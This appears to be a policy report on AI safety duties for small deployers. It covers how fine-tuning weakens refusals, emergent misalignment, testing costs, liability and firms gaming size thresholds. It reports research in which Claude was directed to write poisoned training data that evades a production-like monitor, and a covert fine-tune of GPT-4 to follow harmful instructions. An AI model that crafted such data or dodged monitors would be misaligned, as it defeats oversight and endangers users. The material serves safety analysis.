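Fine-tuning on maths did little damage to any model's safety, while fine-tuning on general instructions made every model much less safe. Training on code barely affected Qwen3 but cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 78% to 14%. So a firm can't tell from the subject of its training data whether its model is still safe. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because each comes from a single run and Seth and colleagues make a tool for repairing this kind of damage.

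Other researchers have found the same effect, sometimes with very little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models with extra safety training went from complying with none of the harmful test requests to complying with more than half after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with the safety training reduced the damage, but compliance still exceeded 52%. The clinic group has 5,000 old messages, 50 times as many examples as the study used.

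*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals simply by making a model worse at everything. An ordinary fine-tune raised the measured rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 percentage points. The model also got slightly worse at the task it was being trained for, which fits the idea of general damage. But equally large random changes to the weights hardly affected the rate of unsafe answers, so the size of the change can't explain the rise on its own.

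The same study fine-tuned a model to summarise articles. Its summaries improved by about 8 points on a standard measure, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. A small firm that checked only the quality of the summaries would have seen an improvement and released the model.

These experiments mostly used small open models, but Williams and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless, commonly used datasets also weakened the safeguards of models that customers could access only through a provider's hosted service. Cheap fine-tuning is also common. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) examined 834,963 models on Hugging Face and found 49,982 with valid adapter files. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a firm can train while leaving the original model unchanged.

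### Medical models

The evidence so far is mixed on whether training models on medical material makes them safer for patients, and much of it suggests that the training makes them less safe.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the general models they came from, using multi-turn Japanese conversations designed to elicit unsafe answers. After medical training, the smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger one's fell from 6.40 to 4.85. Several medical models scored below 4.0 by the third turn, so a one-question test would have missed the lowest scores.

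*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One model family consistently improved, three got worse, and in another the result depended on model size. The improvement in one family suggests that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety when developers design for it.

Some of the harm comes from the model's tone. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found that models given further training on medical text made more overconfident assertions, which tests of factual accuracy don't detect. The study covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its scoring was unreliable for two of its six categories of risky language. Still, overconfidence could be dangerous in triage, because a patient who is firmly told that a chest pain is muscular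 may not call an ambulance.

The harm from a loss of refusals depends on what the product lets people ask. If the clinic group's assistant can only return one of four urgency levels, it can't explain how to commit a crime, however weak its refusals are. The group should worry much more about whether fine-tuning has harmed the assistant's judgement. The companion chatbot will discuss anything with anyone, including users who ask about ending their lives, so a 30-point fall in refusals that might barely matter to the clinic group could be disastrous for the companion firm.

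### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also teach a model bad behaviour that the deployer did not intend. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of deliberately insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) shows that it occurs under many other conditions, including in reasoning models trained with rewards instead of examples.

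A clinic or a shop might train a model on old records without reading them closely, though it wouldn't knowingly train one on sabotaged code. A sales team's transcripts may include years of misleading claims to customers, and a companion firm that selects its most engaging conversations may be selecting the manipulative ones. We don't yet know whether data like this produces broad misbehaviour in practice, but the experiments give reason to check.

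Screening training data before fine-tuning helps but isn't enough. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

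The test was deliberately one-sided, since Claude was trying to cause harm and could practise against the monitor, which is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. An honest small firm is much less likely to produce such data by accident. But a provider that finds nothing wrong with a customer's examples can't conclude that the resulting model is safe, and the companion firm's training data would be mostly fiction and role-play anyway. Someone also has to test the model after fine-tuning.

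### What testing would find, and what it would cost

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, which is close to what a small lender might do. On general safety tests, its refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop many firms would accept. On prompts designed to draw out unlawful discrimination, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of its answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Meanwhile, the measured quality of its decisions improved.

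The model was bad at fair lending even before fine-tuning, and general tests revealed little of that either. This is a good reason to test a system on the job it will do. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) supports doing the same in medicine. It introduces 1,100 high-risk medical questions in ten categories and finds that safety training, medical fine-tuning and separate filters each fail in different ways.

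General tests can also give conflicting results. One medical fine-tune in the *SafeTune* experiments refused about 80% of harmful requests on one standard test and 22% on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety results for fine-tuned models can vary surprisingly even with seemingly trivial changes to the set-up, so a single run can be misleading. A useful check would run several tests, more than once each, on the model before and after fine-tuning.

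A small firm can afford the computing. Suppose each of 1,100 questions takes 1,000 tokens, including the answer, and a million tokens cost €10. (This price and the staff costs below are invented.) One run then costs €11. Ten runs, five before fine-tuning and five after, cost €110, or perhaps twice that if another model grades the answers.

Testing for missed emergencies takes more work. If the assistant misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of getting n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if the assistant ranks 300 out of 300 past emergencies correctly, the clinic group can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

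If 1% of the group's 60,000 yearly messages are emergencies, the group could collect 300 emergency messages from six months of records. A clinician who spends ten minutes confirming what happened to each patient would need 50 hours. At €60 an hour, that costs €3,000, or 5% of the €60,000 a year in the earlier example. The group would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model, but it could reuse most of the cases.

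The companion firm is looking for much rarer failures. To be equally confident that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, it would need 300,000 test conversations without a failure. At 2,000 tokens each, simulating them would cost about €6,000, which the firm can afford with €2.4 million in sales. But simulated users only roughly imitate lonely or unwell people, so the firm would also have to monitor real conversations after launch.

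On these figures, money isn't the companion firm's main obstacle. The firm may have nobody who knows what a person at risk of suicide is likely to say, or how a chatbot should reply. It could hire a specialist for a few weeks, but it may not realise that it needs one.

A firm that finds the damage may not be able to repair it. Some repairs in *SafeTune* take seconds and others take hours of retraining. For the credit assistant, the best combination of repairs only restored the refusal rate for discriminatory prompts to its original 8.3%, and 83.3% of answers still contained a biased justification, more than before fine-tuning. A lender with those results should abandon the product or keep it away from loan decisions.

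### What protection a hosted model keeps

A small firm that uses a hosted model benefits from some of the provider's safety work. Williams and colleagues note that many providers say they monitor how customers use their models, limit fine-tuning, and forbid attempts to get around safety features. Those controls help most against the abuses a provider expects. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons won't catch a triage assistant's mistake in ranking a stroke as routine, because "see a doctor next week" looks harmless on its own.

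A determined customer can also get around the controls on a hosted service. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's hosted service so that it acted on harmful instructions.

Downloadable models vary a lot in their built-in safeguards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested nine models, including three hosted commercial ones. Two small open reasoning models gave unsafe answers 54–58% of the time, compared with roughly 6–22% for ordinary small open models. The commercial models generally did better, though some open ones also did well. The models differ in many ways, so these results don't prove that reasoning training caused the difference. But a firm that chose the wrong free model could start with weak safeguards before doing any fine-tuning.

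Many downloadable models are other people's fine-tunes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations reusing them must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model without a full account of how its supplier trained it. Only some of these models come with notes on safety.

A provider that controls access to its model can act against a small deployer's unsafe product, as OpenAI did in November 2025. FoloToy, a small toy company, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Testers from the US consumer group PIRG found that it would explain where to find knives and how to light matches, and discuss sexual subjects in detail. After PIRG published the results, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, carried out a safety review, and resumed sales before the end of the month.

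OpenAI could cut off access within days, without waiting for a regulator or a court. If the toy bear had run on downloaded weights, the model's developer could not have done this. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had bought and tested the toy, and a company that loses access to one provider can usually switch to another or to an open model.

Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot run for the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, to give pre-written replies, and they tested it in a clinical trial. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, later added a feature that generated new answers. In May 2023, users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie counting and weight loss, which can be dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder, and the association took it offline. The association said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed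 the change.

The association was a small charity with only a handful of paid staff on its telephone helpline, and it relied on a supplier to keep the product as the researchers had tested it. A deployer's test results apply only to the version it tested. A clinic group that uses a hosted model faces the same risk whenever the provider updates the model, so the group needs notice of changes and time to rerun its 300 emergency test cases.

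Large deployers also make mistakes, but the harm can be small. In 2022 the chatbot of Air Canada, an airline with tens of thousands of employees, wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He overpaid for one journey as a result. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay him about C$812.

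None of these three cases is known to have involved fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm and journalists rarely ask whether anyone modified the model. There is strong laboratory evidence that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but little evidence that this has hurt people.

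Three cases also can't show whether small deployers cause more harm than large ones, and neither can the public incident databases. The AI Incident Database, for example, names the alleged deployer in each case but relies heavily on press reports, and the press is more likely to cover an airline's mistake than a florist's. Comparing rates would also require counting the deployed systems, or the people using them, at firms of each size, and nobody has done that.

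### Who should carry the duty

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to the risks from modified models:

- Regulate the firms that modify models. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But it would have to supervise thousands of very different firms, many of which know little about the original model, and the cost could drive small ones out of the market.
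- Make upstream providers responsible for limiting the risk, for example by vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning, or leaving a safety margin for likely changes. There are far fewer providers to supervise. However, they can't foresee every modification, most of these controls don't work once a firm has downloaded the weights, and a nervous provider might forbid useful fine-tuning altogether.
- Add no new regulation, and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules on compensation for harm. This costs firms the least, but small developers may not follow the guidance or even hear of it.

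They recommend that governments issue guidance now, include downstream risks in any duties they place on providers, and prepare narrow duties for modifiers in case those measures fail. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated. The firm must also have significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have some other reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show either that the modified model was safe enough or that the firm had dealt with the danger.

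This test does not consider firm size, which Williams and colleagues call easy to measure but "not a good proxy for risk". They also warn that a compute threshold would miss modifications that use little compute but damage safeguards, which is the weakness of the EU's one-third compute test.

Their test also has a weakness, because it depends on what the firm knows. The fine-tuning experiments show that a firm can destroy a model's safeguards by accident and see only better performance. If the companion firm never tested its model, it would have no duty, since it wouldn't have knowingly altered anything. If it tested the model and found a problem, it would have to register and deal with the problem, so a careless firm would be better off not testing. Requiring every firm that fine-tunes a model for public use to run a basic before-and-after test would remove that incentive, and the arithmetic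 above suggests that the general part of such a test could cost a few hundred euros.

Williams and colleagues also describe how aviation regulators handle changes to aircraft. Anyone who makes a major modification to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the new part, while minor changes require much less evidence. Applying this to language models would require a way to tell major changes from minor ones, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can turn out to be a major change.

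In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) assign responsibilities according to what each firm can observe. They argue that researchers still understand little about how a provider's choices lead to unfair treatment later, so providers should study this and disclose whom they supply. Deployers are closer to the people affected, so they should test the system where it is used. Raman and colleagues also want regulators to choose carefully which systems each rule covers, to avoid overburdening companies with few resources.

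The credit assistant example supports this division. A provider could have noticed the small fall in general refusals but would have had no particular reason to test for fair lending. The table shows who can do each task.

| Task | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training examples | provider and deployer | deployer |
| Rerun general safety tests after fine-tuning | provider or deployer | deployer |
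| Test the system on the job it will do | deployer | deployer |
| Watch for harmful use after launch | provider and deployer | deployer |
| Withdraw a dangerous version | provider or deployer | deployer |

A small firm that downloads a model takes on every task in the table. It may have good reasons, such as keeping patients' messages on its own machines, but it needs more safety expertise than a firm of the same size that uses a hosted service.

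### When a duty on the specialist backfires

Dividing the work doesn't settle how strict each firm's duty should be. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that a weak duty on the downstream firm alone can make the final product less safe. Their model has two firms, a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. In its simplest version, safety is a single number and events happen in this order:

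1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The provider builds the model to safety level g, which costs it g².
4. The specialist raises the level to s, which costs it (s − g)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to s, and the firms share it.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. If the provider's share of the revenue is δ, the profits are:

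provider's profit = δs − g²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)s − (s − g)²

Suppose the provider and the specialist split the revenue equally, so that δ is ½. Without regulation, each firm improves safety until the next small improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The provider stops at ¼ and the specialist adds another ¼, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50. Each firm earns 3/16, or about 0.188.

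Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The provider then knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the provider spends nothing on safety. In that case, the specialist has to pay 0.49², or 0.240, to comply. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The provider also receives 0.245 and, with no safety costs, is better off than before. The specialist has no reason to exceed the minimum, so safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

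With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and safety drops to that minimum. If the minimum is below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by cutting back, so it doesn't. The table adds two stricter policies, also with an equal split.

| Minimum for provider | Minimum for specialist | Provider builds to | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
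|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum for the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the provider does just enough to keep the specialist from quitting and takes all the profit. When the provider has to reach 0.50 itself, the product is equally safe and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The law lets each firm rely on the other to do its part. An informal promise couldn't have done this, because once the provider had built a safer model, the specialist would have earned more by adding only its usual ¼.

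Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some minimum imposed on the specialist alone will backfire. In their version of the 0.49 example, the firms also bargain over the split. The provider ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and the product again reaches only 0.49. Such a minimum can also backfire in a more complicated version where firms invest in performance as well as safety.

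The simplified model assumes that both firms obey the law, that safer products earn more, and that the provider adjusts its safety work to suit the specialist. A provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to make its AI model less safe because one small group of them has a new legal duty. However, in one of the paper's examples with three specialists, safety still fell for two of the three. Users of a companion chatbot may also pay for an affectionate character and care little about its safeguards.

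The most important assumption here is that the specialist can add safety but never reduce it. The fine-tuning experiments contradict this. If the clinic group's training removes some of the safeguards its supplier built, a minimum safety standard for the supplier guarantees less about the final product than the model implies. This strengthens the case for testing the finished assistant, even if the supplier has met a strict standard.

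The division of profit may be the more useful warning for small firms. Under the EU AI Act, the clinic group will probably have to meet the full standard for a high-risk system, while the supplier of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to provide documentation and cooperate. This most resembles the third row of the table, where the specialist pays for most of the safety and keeps none of the profit. Exempting the clinic group would remove its cost but leave nobody responsible for checking whether the assistant recognises a stroke. A safety standard for the supplier would let the group start from a better model and spend its own money on the emergencies that only it can test.

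## How firms change size or shape to stay exempt

An exemption for small deployers gives other deployers a reason to stay small, or to look small. Gaming a size threshold means choosing a firm's size, structure or records in order to avoid the duty that starts there. It takes several forms:

- Staying small. A firm that would otherwise have grown past the threshold stops just below it.
- Entering small. A new firm picks a starting size that keeps it exempt.
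- Splitting. The owners divide one business into two or more companies, each below the threshold, and carry on much as before.
- Using contractors. The firm gives work to freelancers, an outside agency or software, so that it does as much with fewer employees.
- Misreporting. The firm gives the regulator a false count. This is illegal, while the other four are usually legal.

These forms of avoidance do different amounts of damage. A farmer who keeps 2,499 hogs to avoid a rule produces less manure than they would with 4,000, while splitting a 4,000-hog farm on paper leaves the amount of manure unchanged. For an AI deployer, even staying small may protect nobody, because a firm that stops hiring at 49 employees can still add a million users.

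### How economists measure bunching

If a threshold has no effect on firm size, the number of firms changes gradually with size around it. Economists fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes away from the threshold and use it to predict how many should be just below. Bunching is how many more firms there are than predicted.

Suppose a safety duty starts at 50 employees, and a country has these firms (all invented):

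| Employees | Firms predicted by the curve | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 49 | 106 | 146 | +40 |
| 50 | 104 | 84 | −20 |
| 51 | 102 | 92 | −10 |
| 52 | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| 53 | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| 54 | 96 | 94 | −2 |

There are 40 more firms with 49 employees than the curve predicts, and 460 firms with 50 to 54. If the 40 would otherwise have been in that range, then:

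avoidance rate = excess below ÷ (excess below + firms remaining above) = 40 ÷ (40 + 460) = 8%

The result depends on which firms the denominator includes. The same 40 would be a much smaller share of all firms with 50 or more employees.

The spike doesn't show how the firms avoided the duty. Some may have stopped hiring, others may have started with 49 employees, and others may have 53 employees but report 49. Firms can also cluster at a size for reasons unrelated to the law, so a spike that appears only after a rule takes effect is much better evidence of avoidance than one that was already there.

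### Hog farms and the Clean Water Act

The best-documented case involves a US rule on manure. Farmers store manure in pits or lagoons, which can leak or overflow, and spread it on fields, where rain can wash the excess into rivers. The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Permit Regulation and Effluent Limitation Guidelines* (2003) tightened the requirements for large livestock farms under the Clean Water Act. A hog farm counted as large if it had at least 2,500 hogs weighing 55 pounds or more. Large farms had to apply for a permit and plan their manure spreading to suit the soil and crops, which could mean renting more land or hauling manure away.

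A farmer just below the cut-off loses money by growing slightly. Suppose each hog earns $10 a year and compliance costs $5,000 a year (both figures are invented). A farm with 2,499 hogs earns $24,990. Adding one more hog triggers the rule and cuts the profit to $20,000. The farm would need 2,999 hogs to earn $24,990 again, so no farmer who understands the rule would choose a size in between.

In *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, a preliminary draft, Sneeringer and Key (2010) model a farmer who can either comply with the rule or break it and risk a fine. The rule's expected cost is the cost of complying or the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, whichever is lower. A farmer who expects no inspections therefore has no reason to stay below the size threshold. Bunching just below the threshold measures how costly firms expect the rule to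 be as enforced, and its absence may simply mean that they don't expect enforcement.

*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012), by two economists who worked at the US Department of Agriculture, compares farm censuses from before and after the change. It reports that the number of farms varied smoothly across the 2,500 cutoff in 2002 but changed abruptly there by 2007. It estimates that about 8% of potentially regulated operations near the threshold avoided the rule by staying just below it, and as many as 23% did so in some states.

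New farms did this more often. Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), an account of the published study, gives an avoidance rate of 7.7% for all farms that would otherwise have had 2,500 to 5,000 hogs, and 10.5% for new entrants. The abstract of the study, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), attributes the avoidance mainly to farms that entered just below the threshold. This makes sense because a newcomer can build two barns instead of three, while a farmer who already has three gains little by emptying one.

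The main problem with the estimate is that a farm with two standard barns falls just under the Clean Water Act limit, whether or not the farmer is trying to avoid the rule. A standard modern barn holds 1,200 hogs, so two hold 2,400. In the 2010 draft, Sneeringer and Key allowed for this by measuring the excess of farms at 1,200 and 3,600 hogs, where no federal threshold could explain it, and subtracting the average from the excess at 2,400. This lowered the avoidance rate from 7.6% to 4.6%, or about 153 farms. There was already some excess at 2,400 in 2002, but it grew markedly after the rule, while the excess at 1,200 and 3,600 did not. Some of the bunching is therefore probably avoidance, though 8% may be too high. The correction could also be too large if builders settled on 1,200-hog barns partly because two of them fit under the limit.

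In the draft, Sneeringer and Key also found that farms in four states with signs of costlier regulation grew about a quarter less than farms elsewhere, after allowing for earlier trends. That result is harder to interpret because they had no direct measure of enforcement. They classed a state as costly if bunching had appeared there, and farms that bunch have by definition stopped growing.

### What happened to Iowa's rivers

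Bunching matters to the public only if it leads to more harm. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does in Iowa, which raises about a third of US hogs. The study links the state's hog farm records to downstream pollution monitors and compares water quality before and after the 2003 rule.

Ammonia downstream of large farms fell by 6–8 percentage points. The drop was largest in months of heavy rain, when lagoons overflow and fields run off, so the rule probably did reduce spills. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen showed little or no improvement. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt from the new rule. Because mid-sized farms had multiplied relative to large ones, Chen and colleagues estimate that the rule had "little discernible impact on overall water quality". *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations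 on Water Quality* (2025), a summary from Ohio State University, which was involved in the study, gives the study period as 2000 to 2012 and describes the overall effect as not statistically different from zero.

The estimates changed between versions. Chen (2021), in the dissertation *Environmental issues and export competitiveness in U.S. animal agriculture*, estimated that ammonia fell by 4–6 points. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2024), in *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality*, estimated a fall of 6–9 points and also reported a modest gain in oxygen, which the published article no longer supports. All three versions report that ammonia fell downstream of the large farms.

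Simple arithmetic suggests that farmers can't have cancelled the rule's benefits just by moving hogs to exempt farms. Suppose 100 large farms keep 5,000 hogs each, every 1,000 hogs cause one unit of pollution, and the rule cuts pollution at large farms by 7%, or 35 units out of 500. Moving some of those hogs to exempt farms forfeits only the 7% reduction on the hogs that moved, so nearly all of them would have to move before the whole benefit disappeared. But if farmers build 15 additional exempt farms with 2,400 hogs each, the extra 36,000 hogs cause 36 units of pollution, which more than offsets the 35-unit reduction.

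So either exempt farms pollute more per hog than large ones did, or Iowa simply had more hogs. The second is certainly true. Chen and Lade, in *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations*, show that Iowa's herd has grown steadily since 1982. They also show a sharp spike of Iowa farms just below 2,500 hogs. Chen argues that the rule itself encouraged many of the mid-sized farms to enter, which may be right, but several other explanations are possible:

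- Larger barns lower the cost per hog, so small farms were giving way to mid-sized and large ones long before 2003. Many of the mid-sized farms might have appeared anyway.
- Iowa requires a construction permit at the same 2,500-hog size. Farmers who stayed below the line may have been avoiding the state's permit more than the federal rule.
- The federal rule may have been weak. The EPA dropped the universal duty to apply for a permit in 2008. According to Palandri (2025), in *Chronic and Acute Water contamination from Animal Feeding Operations*, the overwhelming majority of farms above the federal size limit in Iowa and North Carolina have no federal permit.
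- River monitors give noisy readings, and a small overall improvement could be too faint to detect.

Exempt farms pollute, whatever the reason there are so many of them. Palandri detected pollution from farms below the federal threshold, using different methods from the Iowa study. The legislators mistakenly treated mid-sized farms as a minor source that would stay minor. According to Sneeringer and Key, the EPA did not allow for changes in farm size when it estimated the rule's costs and benefits.

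### French firms with 49 employees

Most proposals for AI set thresholds by number of employees, unlike the hog rule, which counts animals. The best evidence on employee thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on the whole population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, more productive managers run larger firms. They estimated that the laws must cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce France's distribution of firm sizes.

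The total cost depends on whether wages can fall. In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at under 1% of GDP if they can and over 5% if they can't. The second figure is larger because firms that can't lower wages hire fewer people. In either case, workers lose most and small firms gain.

These estimates come from a model and cover several labour laws together. No AI duty proposed so far would cost a firm nearly as much. But the French study identifies a loss that the hog studies mostly leave out. If a well-run firm stays at 49 employees, customers it could have served have to use worse firms. An AI company with an unusually safe triage tool might also stop at 49 to stay exempt, leaving other patients with a worse tool. Chen's dissertation adapts the French model to hog farms. In that version, less productive farms may do better by shrinking to avoid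 compliance, and the lost output grows with the cost of complying.

The thresholds in US workplace safety law and EU data protection law give firms much weaker reasons to stay just below them. An employer in a low-hazard industry that goes from 11 staff to 10 becomes exempt from routine safety inspections, but the safety standards still apply, and the employer may never have expected an inspection. Under the GDPR, a company that shrinks from 260 staff to 249 gains very little, because the record-keeping exemption covers so few activities. Firms have a strong incentive to avoid a duty only when complying is costly and the exemption actually removes the duty.

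### Avoidance under AI law

Researchers cannot yet measure how many AI deployers stay just below a size threshold to avoid legal duties, because those duties have never applied. Colorado repealed its 50-employee threshold before it took effect, and the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Most research on gaming AI law is therefore prediction.

The fullest account is by Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They borrow the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion, and consider only tactics that obey the letter of the AI Act, defeat its purpose and save the firm money. They sort the tactics by what the firm is trying to escape:

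- The whole Act. A firm might put a person between the AI and the customer and argue that the person makes the decision. If the person approves whatever the machine suggests, the customer is no safer.
- A duty from which the Act exempts some activities. A company might label commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as "open source" on terms that make it nearly useless to anyone else.
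- A stricter category. A company might market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching, because education is a high-risk use.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little of this has been documented under the AI Act so far, and they rely mostly on precedents from other fields. They also cite figures of €400,000 and 17% of development costs to explain the incentive, but these overstate what most deployers would pay. A firm facing a smaller bill has less reason to take legal risks to avoid it.

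The Act bases duties on roles and uses, so none of the main tactics firms use to stay exempt depends on their number of employees. Removing size thresholds would therefore not end gaming, because firms would try to stay just outside whatever category the law used instead.

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with far more duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers might adapt a system through written instructions and a few examples instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that they haven't substantially modified it. The clinic group couldn't avoid a provider's duties this way, because it turned a general-purpose model into a triage tool, and that change of purpose makes it a provider whichever method it used. But a clinic that bought a finished triage product might well choose instructions over fine-tuning to avoid those duties.

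That might be a good result, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, while instructions leave the weights as the supplier tested them. If the law exempts the safer practice, firms that choose it to stay exempt are doing what legislators wanted. The exemption becomes a problem when instructions change the system's behaviour as much as fine-tuning would have, which Yew and colleagues think can happen.

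Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine how developers can build a more capable model without using more training compute, such as by training a new model on an existing one's outputs, enlarging an existing model, or letting a model do more computing each time it answers. They estimate that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch might then need only 5 × 10²⁴, half the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the compute count for such savings.

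They wrote before the European Commission published its July 2025 guidelines, and they describe what developers could do without claiming that any has done it to avoid the law. That motive would be hard to prove. Companies already train small models on the outputs of large ones because small models are cheaper to run, just as farmers have other reasons to build two 1,200-hog barns. The loophole also matters little for small deployers, since the clinic group's fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of any compute threshold.

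A small deployer could most easily stay exempt by keeping its headcount down. The EU's definition of an SME counts employees, working owners and people whom national law treats as employees. It generally doesn't count freelancers or an outside moderation company, and it doesn't count AI agents. A French manufacturer that stops at 49 workers gives up production, whereas a chatbot company can stop at 49, send its customer service to a contractor and keep growing. This is a prediction, but outsourcing requires no legal ingenuity, and many firms will do it simply because it is cheaper.

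### Most firms do not bunch

Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that only around 8% of hog farms near the cut-off avoided the rule. The threshold still saves the regulator from supervising thousands of tiny farms. As the 2010 draft points out, where a few large producers account for most output, a size threshold can cover most of it at low administrative cost.

This reply is fairly strong for hog farms. Suppose 100 farms would have exceeded the limit, but eight stay under it with 2,450 hogs each and the other 92 average 5,000. The eight have 19,600 hogs in total and the 92 have 460,000, so the rule still covers 96% of the animals. The number of hogs is also a reasonable guide to the amount of manure, so a farm can't stay under the limit and become a major polluter.

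With AI deployers and a limit on staff, the same 8% could matter far more. If 99 of 100 deployers have 20,000 users each and the other is the companion firm with two million, eight avoiders that include the companion firm would serve 2.14 million people. The 92 regulated firms would serve 1.84 million. (The companion firm has only six staff, so it would be exempt without having to avoid anything.)

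AI deployers may also cluster just below the size threshold more than farmers do. Hog farms avoided the rule mainly when they were new, and a large share of AI deployers are new. They also don't have to empty barns to shrink, and can restructure in weeks.

Some gaming also doesn't show up as bunching. *CAFO Tricks of the Trade* (2024), by the US environmental group the Sierra Club, describes a Midwestern hog farm with 4,400 animals and a federal permit. In 2019, a relative of the operator became the permit holder. The relative then told the state agency that the farm was two farms with separate owners, one with 2,050 hogs and the other with 2,400. The agency accepted this and ended the permit in 2021. According to the Sierra Club, nothing changed for the neighbours. The group campaigns against such farms and altered the names, so outsiders can't easily check its account. If it is right, a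 search for farms with 2,400 to 2,499 hogs would find only one of the two, and the other would look like an ordinary mid-sized farm.

### Remedies

Rules usually counter splitting by counting connected businesses together. Under *Concentrated animal feeding operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, two farms under common ownership count as one if they adjoin or share a waste disposal system. Much depends on how ownership is defined. In the Sierra Club's example, the two sites were next to each other, but the agency concluded that they had different owners, even though the land under the second belonged to a trust in the name of the first operator's father.

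The word "adjoin" is a second weak point. Iowa Farm Bureau's *When are livestock sites deemed to be one animal feeding operation?* notes that the federal rule does not define it. Iowa's rules use distances instead. In the text published by the Iowa Legislature (2026), indoor hog sites count as adjacent for state permits if they are less than 1,250 feet apart, or less than 2,500 feet if together they hold the equivalent of 2,500 hogs or more. An owner who wants two separate 2,400-hog farms therefore needs them almost half a mile apart. Measured distances are easy to check, but they also let owners work out exactly how far apart to build so that their sites count as separate.

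EU law already counts linked companies together, including companies that the same people control if they operate in the same or neighbouring markets. The founders of the companion firm therefore couldn't lower its headcount by putting each chatbot character in its own company. A company run by a cousin, or tied to the founders only by contract, would be harder to catch. Stricter rules on linked companies also burden honest firms, such as the clinic group, which loses a relief because each clinic is a separate company.

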